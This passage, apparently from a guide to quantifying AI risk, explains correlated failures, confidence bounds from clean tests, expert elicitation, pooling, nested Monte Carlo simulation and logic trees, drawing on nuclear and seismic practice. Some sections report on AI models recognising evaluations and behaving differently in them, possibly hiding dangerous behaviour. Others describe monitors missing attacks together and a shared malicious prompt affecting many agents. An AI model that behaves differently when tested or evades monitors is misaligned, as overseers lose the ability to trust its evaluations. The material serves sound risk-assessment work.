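Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and nuclear analysts call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The NRC illustrates it with their figures for two valves, either of which can do the job. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, but the mean of the squared probability is 0.000006, which is 2.7 times the square of the mean. A correct simulation draws one value of q in each round and uses it for both valves, because separate draws would treat what is known about one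 valve as irrelevant to the other. Analysts often delete accident sequences whose estimated frequency falls below a cut-off, so an estimate that is too low because it ignores the correlation can also remove a sequence that belongs in the model.

Once q is fixed, the two valves still fail independently, so this effect differs from a *common-cause failure*, in which a single event, such as a power cut, disables both. The NRC warns that accounting for one of these effects doesn't account for the other.

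### Many copies of one model

Running 60 copies of an AI system for one month can carry the same risk as running one copy for 60 months. In either case, the total risk is 95%, 76% or 5%, depending on what the 5% estimate means. But the operators of a single copy can stop if they see warning signs in the third month, whereas operators running 60 copies at once may take most of the risk before they learn anything.

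Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 5% chance of a serious incident this month. The three meanings of that 5% all give an expected 50 incidents, but they give very different chances of extreme outcomes. If the rate is known and the copies are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 30 and 75. If all the copies share an unknown rate distributed as Beta(1,19), there is a 2% chance of no incidents and about a 14% chance of more than 100. If the 5% is the chance that the model has a harmful disposition, there will be either no incidents or 1,000. Shared uncertainty therefore makes both a month without incidents and simultaneous failure more likely.

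Simultaneous failure matters most if some copies are meant to check the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models and so share weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single malicious prompt could affect every agent built on the same model. The agents would then agree on the same wrong answer, which would make it look reliable.

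Using different models helps less than it would if they failed independently. In a well-known experiment on ordinary software, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by 23 AI models and again found substantial joint failure. The evidence on which models fail together is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared error among larger models and among models from the same company. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that correlation depended on the models' capability and not on which company made them. Two highly capable models from different companies were more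 correlated than two weak models from the same company.

An analyst therefore can't calculate how often two AI monitors will both miss an attack by multiplying their separate miss rates. If each misses 5% of attacks, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Testing both on the same attacks and counting how many get past both gives a direct estimate, at least for attacks of that kind.

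## Where do the probability distributions come from?

Some of the distributions in a risk model come from data, and the rest come from people's judgement. Test results are the simplest data. Suppose an AI system gives no harmful answers in 1,000 independent tests. Its observed failure rate is zero, but it might still fail one time in 2,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that a standard statistical estimate gives failures that nobody has observed a probability of zero, which is no use to a decision-maker who wants to avoid risk.

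### What 1,000 clean tests show

If the system fails each test with probability q, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, the tester solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,000 clean tests, it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to 1934, and medical researchers apply them to complications that no patient has yet had.

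The bound means that a system with a rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. To get a probability distribution for the rate, the analyst also needs a prior distribution, which describes what they believed before the tests. Each clean test multiplies the prior density by (1 − q), as each safe month did in the earlier example of unknown monthly risk. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely, Beta(1,1), therefore becomes Beta(1,1001), with density 1001(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰.

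| Prior distribution | Mean after 1,000 clean tests | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), all rates equally likely | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| Beta(1,19), with a mean of 5% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.29% |
| Beta(½,½), weighted towards 0 and 1 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.19% |

With the first prior, one failure in the 1,000 tests would have doubled the mean to 0.2% and raised the 95th percentile to 0.47%.

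These priors all rule out a system that never fails. An analyst who starts with a 50% belief that failure is impossible, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible failure rates, ends up 99.9% sure that failure is impossible after the failure-free tests. As with certified aircraft software, nearly all of that confidence comes from the initial belief.

Clean tests, in which no prompt produces a harmful answer, are much less informative about rare harms than about common ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a system has a given harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts favour the lower one by a factor of almost 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. It takes 299 clean prompts to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, but almost 300,000 to rule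 out a rate of one in 100,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. At the same confidence, a clean result on it would rule out only rates above 0.14%, or 1,400 harmful answers per million requests.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. If a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on how the system answered the last. The testers also have to know their success rates against both kinds of system, and few developers report these rates.

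### What the bound leaves out

The rule of three covers only sampling error, the luck involved in which tests the tester happened to run. It also assumes that the tests are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Authors tend to write many variants of the same request, and a system that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which n prompts in families of m are worth roughly

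n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 294. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 harmful prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can go wrong. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so Kaur could not work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

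A larger problem is that tests may differ from real use. If almost all real requests are of a kind that is nearly absent from the tests, a system that fails only on that kind could pass every test and still fail nearly every user. Passing every test therefore puts no limit on the real failure rate unless we assume something about how the test requests relate to the real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for text similarity with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, but there is no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

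Testers may also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ecological problem of estimating the chance that the next animal seen belongs to an unrecorded species. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If five types of failure each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 0.5%. Developers who check this estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good enough may stop on a value that is low by luck. The paper's method gives an upper bound on the chance of a new type of failure that stays valid however often developers check it. The paper also has a version for test tasks that differ from real ones, but the developer must still specify what real use will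 be like.

Finally, AI systems may recognise tests and behave differently in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model can consider this without acting on it, but in Anthropic's own audits, signals inside the same model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

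Models sometimes behave worse in safety tests than in real use, although people usually worry about the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A risk estimate based on those tests would have been too high, but an estimate would be too low if the model hid dangerous behaviour during testing.

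An analyst can account for all this by adding another uncertain input, the ratio of the real failure rate to the test failure rate. If tests put the failure rate at 0.1% and the ratio could be anywhere from 1/5 to 5, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.5%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty about the test failure rate but not about the ratio. Unless someone has measured both rates, as OpenAI did, the ratio has to come from expert judgement.

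### Asking experts for a distribution

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") in their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first works alone, studying the evidence and giving four numbers for every uncertain quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Experts give the best guess after the two extremes so that they don't start from it and set the extremes too close to it.

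A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss their evidence and find out whether they understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree, and afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of numbers, which the analyst combines.

Suppose that an expert estimates the number of capable groups in the hypothetical attack model. The expert answers 10 at the lowest, 50 at the highest and 20 as a best guess, with 70% confidence in the range. To compare experts who stated different confidence levels, the analyst stretches each range to a common level, such as 90%, by multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90/70:

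low = 20 − (20 − 10) × 90/70 = 7.1

high = 20 + (50 − 20) × 90/70 = 58.6

A lognormal distribution with these values as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of about 20 and an error factor of 2.9. This is almost the same as the distribution in the running example.

Fitting a distribution involves choices that can matter as much as the expert's answers. The calculation above treats the best guess as roughly the median, but Murray and colleagues treat it as the *mode*, the most likely single value. In a lognormal distribution the mode is below the median. If 20 were the mode and the error factor were 3, the median number of groups would be 31 instead of 20, and the mean would be 39 instead of 25. The stretching rule can also fail when a range covers several orders of magnitude. If an expert put the chance of success per attempt between 0.0001 and 0.01, with a best guess of 0.001 and 70%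 confidence, the rule would give a negative lower limit, so the analyst should stretch the logarithms instead.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked epidemiologists and ecologists about disease rates and animal populations. Even with the four-step questions, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time contained it 68% of the time. The gap tended to be larger when the researchers set the confidence level instead of letting the experts choose it.

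A gap of that size has a large effect on a skewed input. Suppose the experts who gave the range for the chance of success in the attack model were overconfident to the same degree but right about the median. Correcting for this would make the standard deviation of the logarithm about 1.3 times as large. The error factor would rise from 10 to 19, and the mean chance of success would nearly double, from 0.0027 to 0.005.

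Such estimates are difficult to make for AI risk because experts seldom find out whether they were right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the obstacles to detailed risk models. An expert is *well calibrated* if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, so Murray and colleagues have also experimented with language models as additional estimators.

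### Weighting experts by their calibration

Roger Cooke's *classical model* measures calibration instead of assuming it. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten or more calibration questions from their field, to which the analyst knows the answers. For each one they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest number. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern as

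D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ are the expected shares and sᵢ the observed ones. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the numbers of true answers that fall into the four intervals are 1, 4, 5 and 0, giving an accuracy of 0.68. For the second, the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers are outside the expert's 90% ranges, and the accuracy is 0.002. The model multiplies accuracy by a score for how narrow the expert's distributions are, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, so narrow ranges help only experts who are also accurate. With equally narrow ranges, the first expert would get nearly 400 times the weight of the second, and with a cut-off of 0.05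 the second would get none.

Low scores are common. Colson and Cooke reported in 2018 that 227 of 320 experts in professional studies had an accuracy below 0.05. A group can still do well if a few of its members are well calibrated, which is the main argument for weighting. The main argument against it is that ten questions are a small sample, so the weights may reflect luck.

To test whether weighting beats equal weights, researchers have to score the weighted combination on questions they did not use to set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises the expert's weight for that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross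 Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead set aside larger groups of questions in 33 later studies and found that weighting did better in 26. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about once in a thousand times.

The later evidence favours weighting, although one of the two researchers who produced it invented the method. The evidence also comes from fields where analysts could find good calibration questions. For the attack model, such questions could cover recent numbers of criminal groups or intrusions. Equal weights are easier to defend for the loss of human control over AI, because there are no past cases to ask about and skill at predicting next year's AI test scores may not carry over.

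### Combining 1% and 50%

Suppose that one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. *Pooling* means combining such judgements into one, and the result depends heavily on the rule used. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. To calculate the latter, the analyst converts the probabilities to odds of 1/99 and 1, takes the square root of their product (about 0.1), and converts the result back to a probability. With only two experts, the median equals the arithmetic mean, but with more it can differ.

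| Pooling rule | Experts at 1% and 50% | Experts at 1%, 5% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 25.5% | 18.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| Median | 25.5% | 5% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the two experts has the right model and nobody knows which. There is then a 50% chance that the probability is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 50%, so the ordinary rules of probability give the average, 25.5%. The arithmetic mean also prevents a very low estimate from cancelling out a high one. If the lower estimate fell from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 25.5% to 25.0%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9.1% to 1%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts think.

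One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts learn something before or after the analyst pools their views. Suppose both experts accept evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean gives 50% in either order, but the arithmetic mean gives 50% if the experts update first and 77% if the analyst pools first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the evidence also makes the second expert, who thought catastrophe more likely, more credible. Adjusting the weights accordingly gives 77% in both orders.

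Forecasting data also support the geometric mean. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) averaged the log-odds of forecasts of world events, then moved the result further from 50%. This predicted better than a plain average, probably because each forecaster had only part of the available information. The outcomes of those events soon became known, so the results are weak evidence about how to combine estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The choice of averaging rule has been central to the dispute over one well-known estimate of that risk.

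The median protects against careless or strategic answers, because an expert who says 99% has no more influence on it than one who says 60%. For the same reason it can ignore a large minority. If 51 experts say 1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 1%. (Evidence theory has a separate method, Dempster's rule, which combines weights of evidence instead of probabilities.)

### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within them

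When experts give whole distributions, the combined spread has two sources. Suppose that two experts estimate the chance of success per attack attempt. One has a median of 0.0001 and the other a median of 0.01, and both give an error factor of 3. If the analyst mixes the two distributions equally, the variance of the logarithm is

5.75 = 0.45 (average within each expert) + 5.30 (between their medians)

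Over 90% of the mixture's variance comes from disagreement between the experts. The mixture has two humps, with very little probability around 0.001. If the analyst instead averages the logarithms of the experts' percentiles, the resulting distribution has a single hump, with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 3, so its 90% range runs from 0.0003 to 0.003. Each expert gives only about a 4% chance that the true value is in that range. Averaging percentiles makes sense if the experts' errors cancel out, but it is misleading if they hold rival theories of how attacks work.

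A single expert with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 52 would have the same variance as the mixture. That expert doesn't know the answer, whereas the two experts each think they roughly know it, so an analyst could look for evidence that distinguishes their theories. Discussion doesn't always resolve disagreements between experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a debate of about eight weeks between sceptics and concerned forecasters on the risk of an existential catastrophe, after which the two groups were almost as far apart as when they began. Lohn cites figures of 0.001 and 0.25 for two such groups. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 0.126, whereas the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.018.

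*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean to 14.4%. Neither figure represents a shared opinion, and the answers date from 2023, before several years of rapid progress in AI.

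The wording of the question also affected the results. Another group of respondents gave the probability of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely over the same period, but the median answer was higher, at 10%. Each respondent gave a single number, so the spread of answers measures disagreement between researchers, not how unsure each of them was.

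## How is uncertainty carried through a risk model?

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst has to work out what those distributions imply for the result. The usual method is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means drawing the inputs at random many times, calculating the result each time and collecting the results into a distribution. To keep randomness and ignorance apart, the simulation needs two loops, one inside the other. For the hypothetical attack model, the steps are:

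1. Draw one value each for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success.
2. Multiply the three values to get an attack rate, λ, and hold it fixed.
3. Simulate many years, say 10,000, drawing the number of attacks in each year from the Poisson distribution with rate λ.
4. Record the share of those years with at least one attack, at least two, and so on. These shares form one risk curve.
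5. Go back to step 1 and repeat, say 1,000 times, to obtain 1,000 risk curves.

The outer loop (steps 1, 2 and 5) represents ignorance, and the inner loop (steps 3 and 4) represents randomness. Three hypothetical outer draws might produce these curves:

| Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Rate (λ) | At least one attack in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.0029 | 0.29% | 0.0004% |
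| 35 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 13% | 0.9% |

Each row shows the risk if those inputs were the true ones, and the differences between rows show how uncertain the analyst is about the inputs. In a model this simple, the Poisson formula gives the shares exactly and could replace the inner loop, but models with many kinds of random event usually have no such formula. An input that varies from one attempt to the next in a known way belongs in the inner loop instead, so the analyst has to classify each input before writing the program.

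### What merging the loops loses

A simpler program has a single loop and draws new inputs for every simulated year. In the attack model, about 3.1% of those years would contain at least one attack. This is the right probability for a bet on next year, but the program can't show how much it might change if the analyst learned the true inputs. The nested version gives a 90% range of 0.07% to 13% for that probability.

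Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, note that engineers who estimate the probability that a structure will fail typically want an upper percentile of that probability as well as its average, to be sure that epistemic uncertainty is under control. If the epistemic and aleatory loops are merged, the simulation gives only the average.

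A merged program can also overstate the risk over longer periods. If it draws new inputs for each year of a decade, it treats the years as independent and calculates a 27% chance of at least one attack instead of the correct 19%.

Nesting increases computing time. A thousand outer draws with 10,000 simulated years each require ten million model runs, which is trivial for a model that multiplies three numbers but infeasible for one that takes minutes to run. *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty* (Chojnacki, Baccou and Destercke, 2007) gives a hypothetical example that represents ignorance with intervals instead of distributions. The full calculation takes 2,100 runs, but deciding beforehand which summary of the result is needed reduces this to between 100 and 200.

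Analysts can also spread the outer draws more evenly with *Latin hypercube sampling*. They divide each input's distribution into as many slices of equal probability as there are draws, take one value from each slice, and combine the values of different inputs in random order. With five draws for the number of capable groups, one value always falls below about 11 and another above about 35. Five ordinary random draws would miss the top slice about a third of the time.

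### Solving the attack model by hand

The attack model needs no simulation to find the distribution of the rate. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln λ = ln N + ln a + ln p

Each term on the right follows a normal distribution. If the inputs are independent, the sum is normal too, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. With the spreads calculated from the error factors of 3, 2 and 10,

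σ² = 0.45 + 0.18 + 1.96 = 2.58

so σ is 1.61. The median rate, as before, is 0.01. The error factor of the rate is exp(1.645 × 1.61), or about 14. Dividing and multiplying the median by 14 gives a 5th percentile of 0.0007 attacks a year and a 95th percentile of 0.14. The mean is

0.01 × exp(2.58 / 2) = 0.036

The mean is 3.6 times the median because the distribution is symmetric in ratios but not in differences. A rate ten times the median is as likely as a rate one tenth of the median, but the high rate is 0.09 above the median and the low one only 0.009 below it, so high rates raise the mean more than low rates reduce it. The more skewed an input is, the more it raises the ratio of mean to median. The means of the three inputs are 1.25, 1.09 and 2.66 times their medians, and these factors multiply to 3.6.

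There is a 79% chance that the true rate is below the mean. Rates in the top 5% of the distribution account for almost half of the mean, which makes the mean hard to estimate by simulation. In 200 ordinary random draws, only about ten will come from the top 5%, and the estimated mean will have a standard error of about 25% of the mean.

### When the inputs are not independent

The calculation so far assumes that learning the value of one input would not change the analyst's estimates of the others. This is doubtful in the attack model. If AI turns out to be more useful to attackers than expected, more groups will be capable of an attack, each may try more often, and each attempt may be more likely to succeed.

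In the extreme case of full dependence, all three inputs are always at the same percentile. The standard deviations then add up instead of the variances:

σ = 0.67 + 0.42 + 1.40 = 2.49

The 95th percentile of the rate is now the product of the three 95th percentiles, 60 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.6 attacks a year. The mean is 0.01 × exp(2.49² / 2), or about 0.22. The table also shows two cases of partial dependence, with correlations between the logarithms of the inputs.

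| Assumption about the inputs | Median rate | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0.14 | 0.036 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.090 |
| Fully dependent | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of −0.5 between groups and success only | 0.010 | 0.0012 | 0.083 | 0.023 |

In the last row, AI increases the number of groups mainly by enabling unskilled ones to try, and their attempts usually fail. Dependence can therefore lower the risk as well as raise it.

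All four rows have the same median and the same input distributions. An analyst who checked every input carefully but multiplied them as if they were independent could still underestimate the mean rate by a factor of six. Leaving correlations out of a model amounts to setting them to zero, which needs as much evidence as any other value. Two safeguards that share an unknown failure probability raise a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events.

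One remedy is a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. But experts may find it hard to estimate a correlation between logarithms, and modeling the common cause is often easier. The outer loop could first draw a value for how much AI helps attackers, then draw the three inputs from distributions that depend on that value. For this, experts would estimate how many groups to expect if AI helps a lot and if it helps only a little, which is a question about their own field.

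### The US reactor study of 1990

Nuclear analysts used the two-level approach on a large scale in NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American power plants. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) summarises the results. One aim of the study was to answer a main criticism of the Commission's 1975 reactor study by including numerical estimates of uncertainty.

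Gorham, Breeding and colleagues (1993), in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, explain the method. The analysts calculated the yearly risk as a chain:

risk = f × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × c

Here f lists how often events such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power start an accident. P₁ gives the probability that each event leads to each type of damage to the reactor core, and P₂ gives the probabilities of the ways the accident can then develop. P₃ sorts the outcomes into groups with similar releases of radioactive material, and c gives the average harm from each group over the possible weather conditions. These tables serve the same purpose as the inner loop, but use calculated probabilities instead of simulated accidents.

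For the outer loop, the analysts chose more than 100 uncertain quantities for each plant and used Latin hypercube sampling to draw 150 to 250 sets of values. They ran each set through the whole chain to produce a complete risk curve, so each plant had a family of curves.

The analysts separated ignorance from randomness. For example, a reactor's containment building has only one bursting pressure, but nobody can test the building to destruction to find it. The analysts therefore drew one pressure for each set and kept it fixed throughout that calculation. Within every set, they used probabilities to represent events that seemed truly random. The division was less clear in practice, and experts often disagreed about whether an event was random.

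Seven expert panels, each with three to ten members, provided distributions for the most important quantities. The experts practised on questions with known answers, took one to four months to prepare their analyses, and discussed their methods as a group. Each then gave numbers in private, and the analysts weighted all members of a panel equally.

Early in the project, the analysts had tried a simpler method. They ran the calculation three times, with all the assumptions optimistic, then all central, then all pessimistic. They made little use of this method because combining so many pessimistic assumptions gave extreme upper bounds. In the attack model, it would mean multiplying the three 95th percentiles, which gives 0.6 attacks a year. If the inputs are independent, the rate has only a 0.5% chance of being higher than 0.6, so that figure is much more pessimistic than the rate's 95th percentile.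 If the inputs are fully dependent, 0.6 is exactly the 95th percentile.

Some of the results for the Surry plant in Virginia, in core-damage accidents per million years of reactor operation, were:

| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internal causes, such as equipment failure | 6.8 | 23 | 41 | 130 |
| Breaks in connected pipes that bypass the containment (included above) | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
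| Earthquakes, Livermore hazard estimate | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI hazard estimate | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

The mean for breaks that bypass the containment is over 30 times the median, a much larger gap than in the attack model. With distributions this wide, the mean depends on which draws enter the sample. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that this alone could change an estimated mean by about a factor of two.

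The means of several risks also add up to the mean of their total, which is not generally true of medians. The means for the seven types of internal accident at Surry add up to the mean total, 41, but their medians add up to only about 16, well below the median total of 23. Adding up the median risks from several AI scenarios will likewise underestimate the median total if the distributions are skewed like these.

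The study's analysts ran out of time to include uncertainty about the effects of a release outside the plant, except for uncertainty about the weather. Reviewers advised caution with any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events that nobody had studied could matter more at that level. The study's median estimate for breaks that bypass the containment is below that threshold.

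The two rows for earthquakes show model uncertainty. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had each estimated how often earthquakes of different strengths strike the sites of American plants. Both relied heavily on expert judgement but used different methods, and Livermore's estimate led to a mean nearly five times as high as EPRI's. The Commission considered both methods sound and reported the results separately. A decision-maker who needed one number would have had to choose one result or take a weighted average. Equal weights would give a mean of about 73 per million reactor-years.

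### Weighting rival models

Specialists in earthquake hazard usually combine rival models in a *logic tree*. Each fork in the tree is a question on which experts disagree, such as which equation best predicts how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake. The branches are the possible answers, each with a weight. OpenQuake's *Logic Trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, explains that the weights at each fork add up to one. A path that takes one answer at every fork defines a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. In a nested simulation, the choice of path belongs in the outer loop.

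The weights look like probabilities, but it's unclear of what. If a weight of 0.3 is the probability that a model is true, exactly one of the models at the fork must be true. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) question whether the branches in real trees are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Two equations for ground shaking may share most of their data and assumptions, and all the equations in a tree may be wrong.

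Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is an obstacle only if a branch is taken to mean that its model is "true". A weight could instead be the probability that a model is the best one in the tree. Exactly one model is the best (barring ties), so the weights can follow the rules of probability. But the best model in the tree may still be badly wrong, so the true hazard could be outside the range of all the branches.

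Researchers still disagree about logic trees. Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks. They propose ensemble modelling, which treats the available models as a sample from a wider distribution, so the truth can lie between or beyond them. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, were still looking for the right interpretation of the weights. Practitioners also disagree about whether to report percentiles of a tree's results or only the mean.

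### What an AI logic tree would branch on

A logic tree for AI-assisted attacks would need forks for questions that more data on the existing inputs can't settle. These include whether an AI system's performance in tests carries over to real attacks, whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, whether AI capabilities rise steadily or jump during the forecast period, and whether attackers give up or find another route when one is blocked. A tree for the loss of human control might branch on whether training can produce a system that hides its aims. The dependence between inputs could also be a fork, since it changes the mean rate in the attack model from 0.036 to 0.22.

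A small hypothetical tree has two forks. The analyst gives 60% weight to the view that test results carry over to real attacks, in which case the median rate stays at 0.01 a year. If the results don't carry over, the chance of success is a fifth as high and the rate falls to 0.002. The analyst also gives 20% weight to the view that attacks inspire imitators, in which case each attack has a 50% chance of leading to one more in the same year.

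| Test results carry over | Attacks inspire imitators | Weight | At least one attack in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 48% | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| No | No | 32% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The weighted average chance of two or more attacks is 0.07%, and almost all of it comes from the two branches with imitators. Halving the weight on imitators would cut the average by about half, to 0.037%. If the analyst had never thought of imitators, the average would be 0.003%, less than a twentieth of the original figure. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) reports a similar result for earthquakes, finding that the weights on the equations for ground shaking influenced the hazard less than the selection of equations did.

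For AI risk, this suggests spending more effort on finding rival models than on refining their weights. The branches will rarely be as distinct as in the example. Test results may carry over for writing phishing messages but not for breaking into a power grid, so "yes" and "no" are not mutually exclusive. The list of forks will also be incomplete. Chowdhary and Dupuis think that omitting an important part of a system may be the hardest form of ignorance to quantify. An analyst can add a branch for "none of these models" and give it a weight, but has no attack rate for it. This is one reason some analysts prefer to calculate bounds instead of a single distribution.

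## How uncertain is a detailed model of AI-enabled cyberattacks?

In December 2025, the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI published nine detailed models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to an elite state unit that steals weapons designs. SaferAI estimated the expected yearly damage in dollars at three levels of AI capability: a baseline without useful AI, the best AI available in October 2025, and a hypothetical "saturated" level at which AI reliably solves every task on two hacking tests.

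Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

### Estimating the damage without AI

All nine models multiply the four factors that the hypothetical attack model simplifies:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

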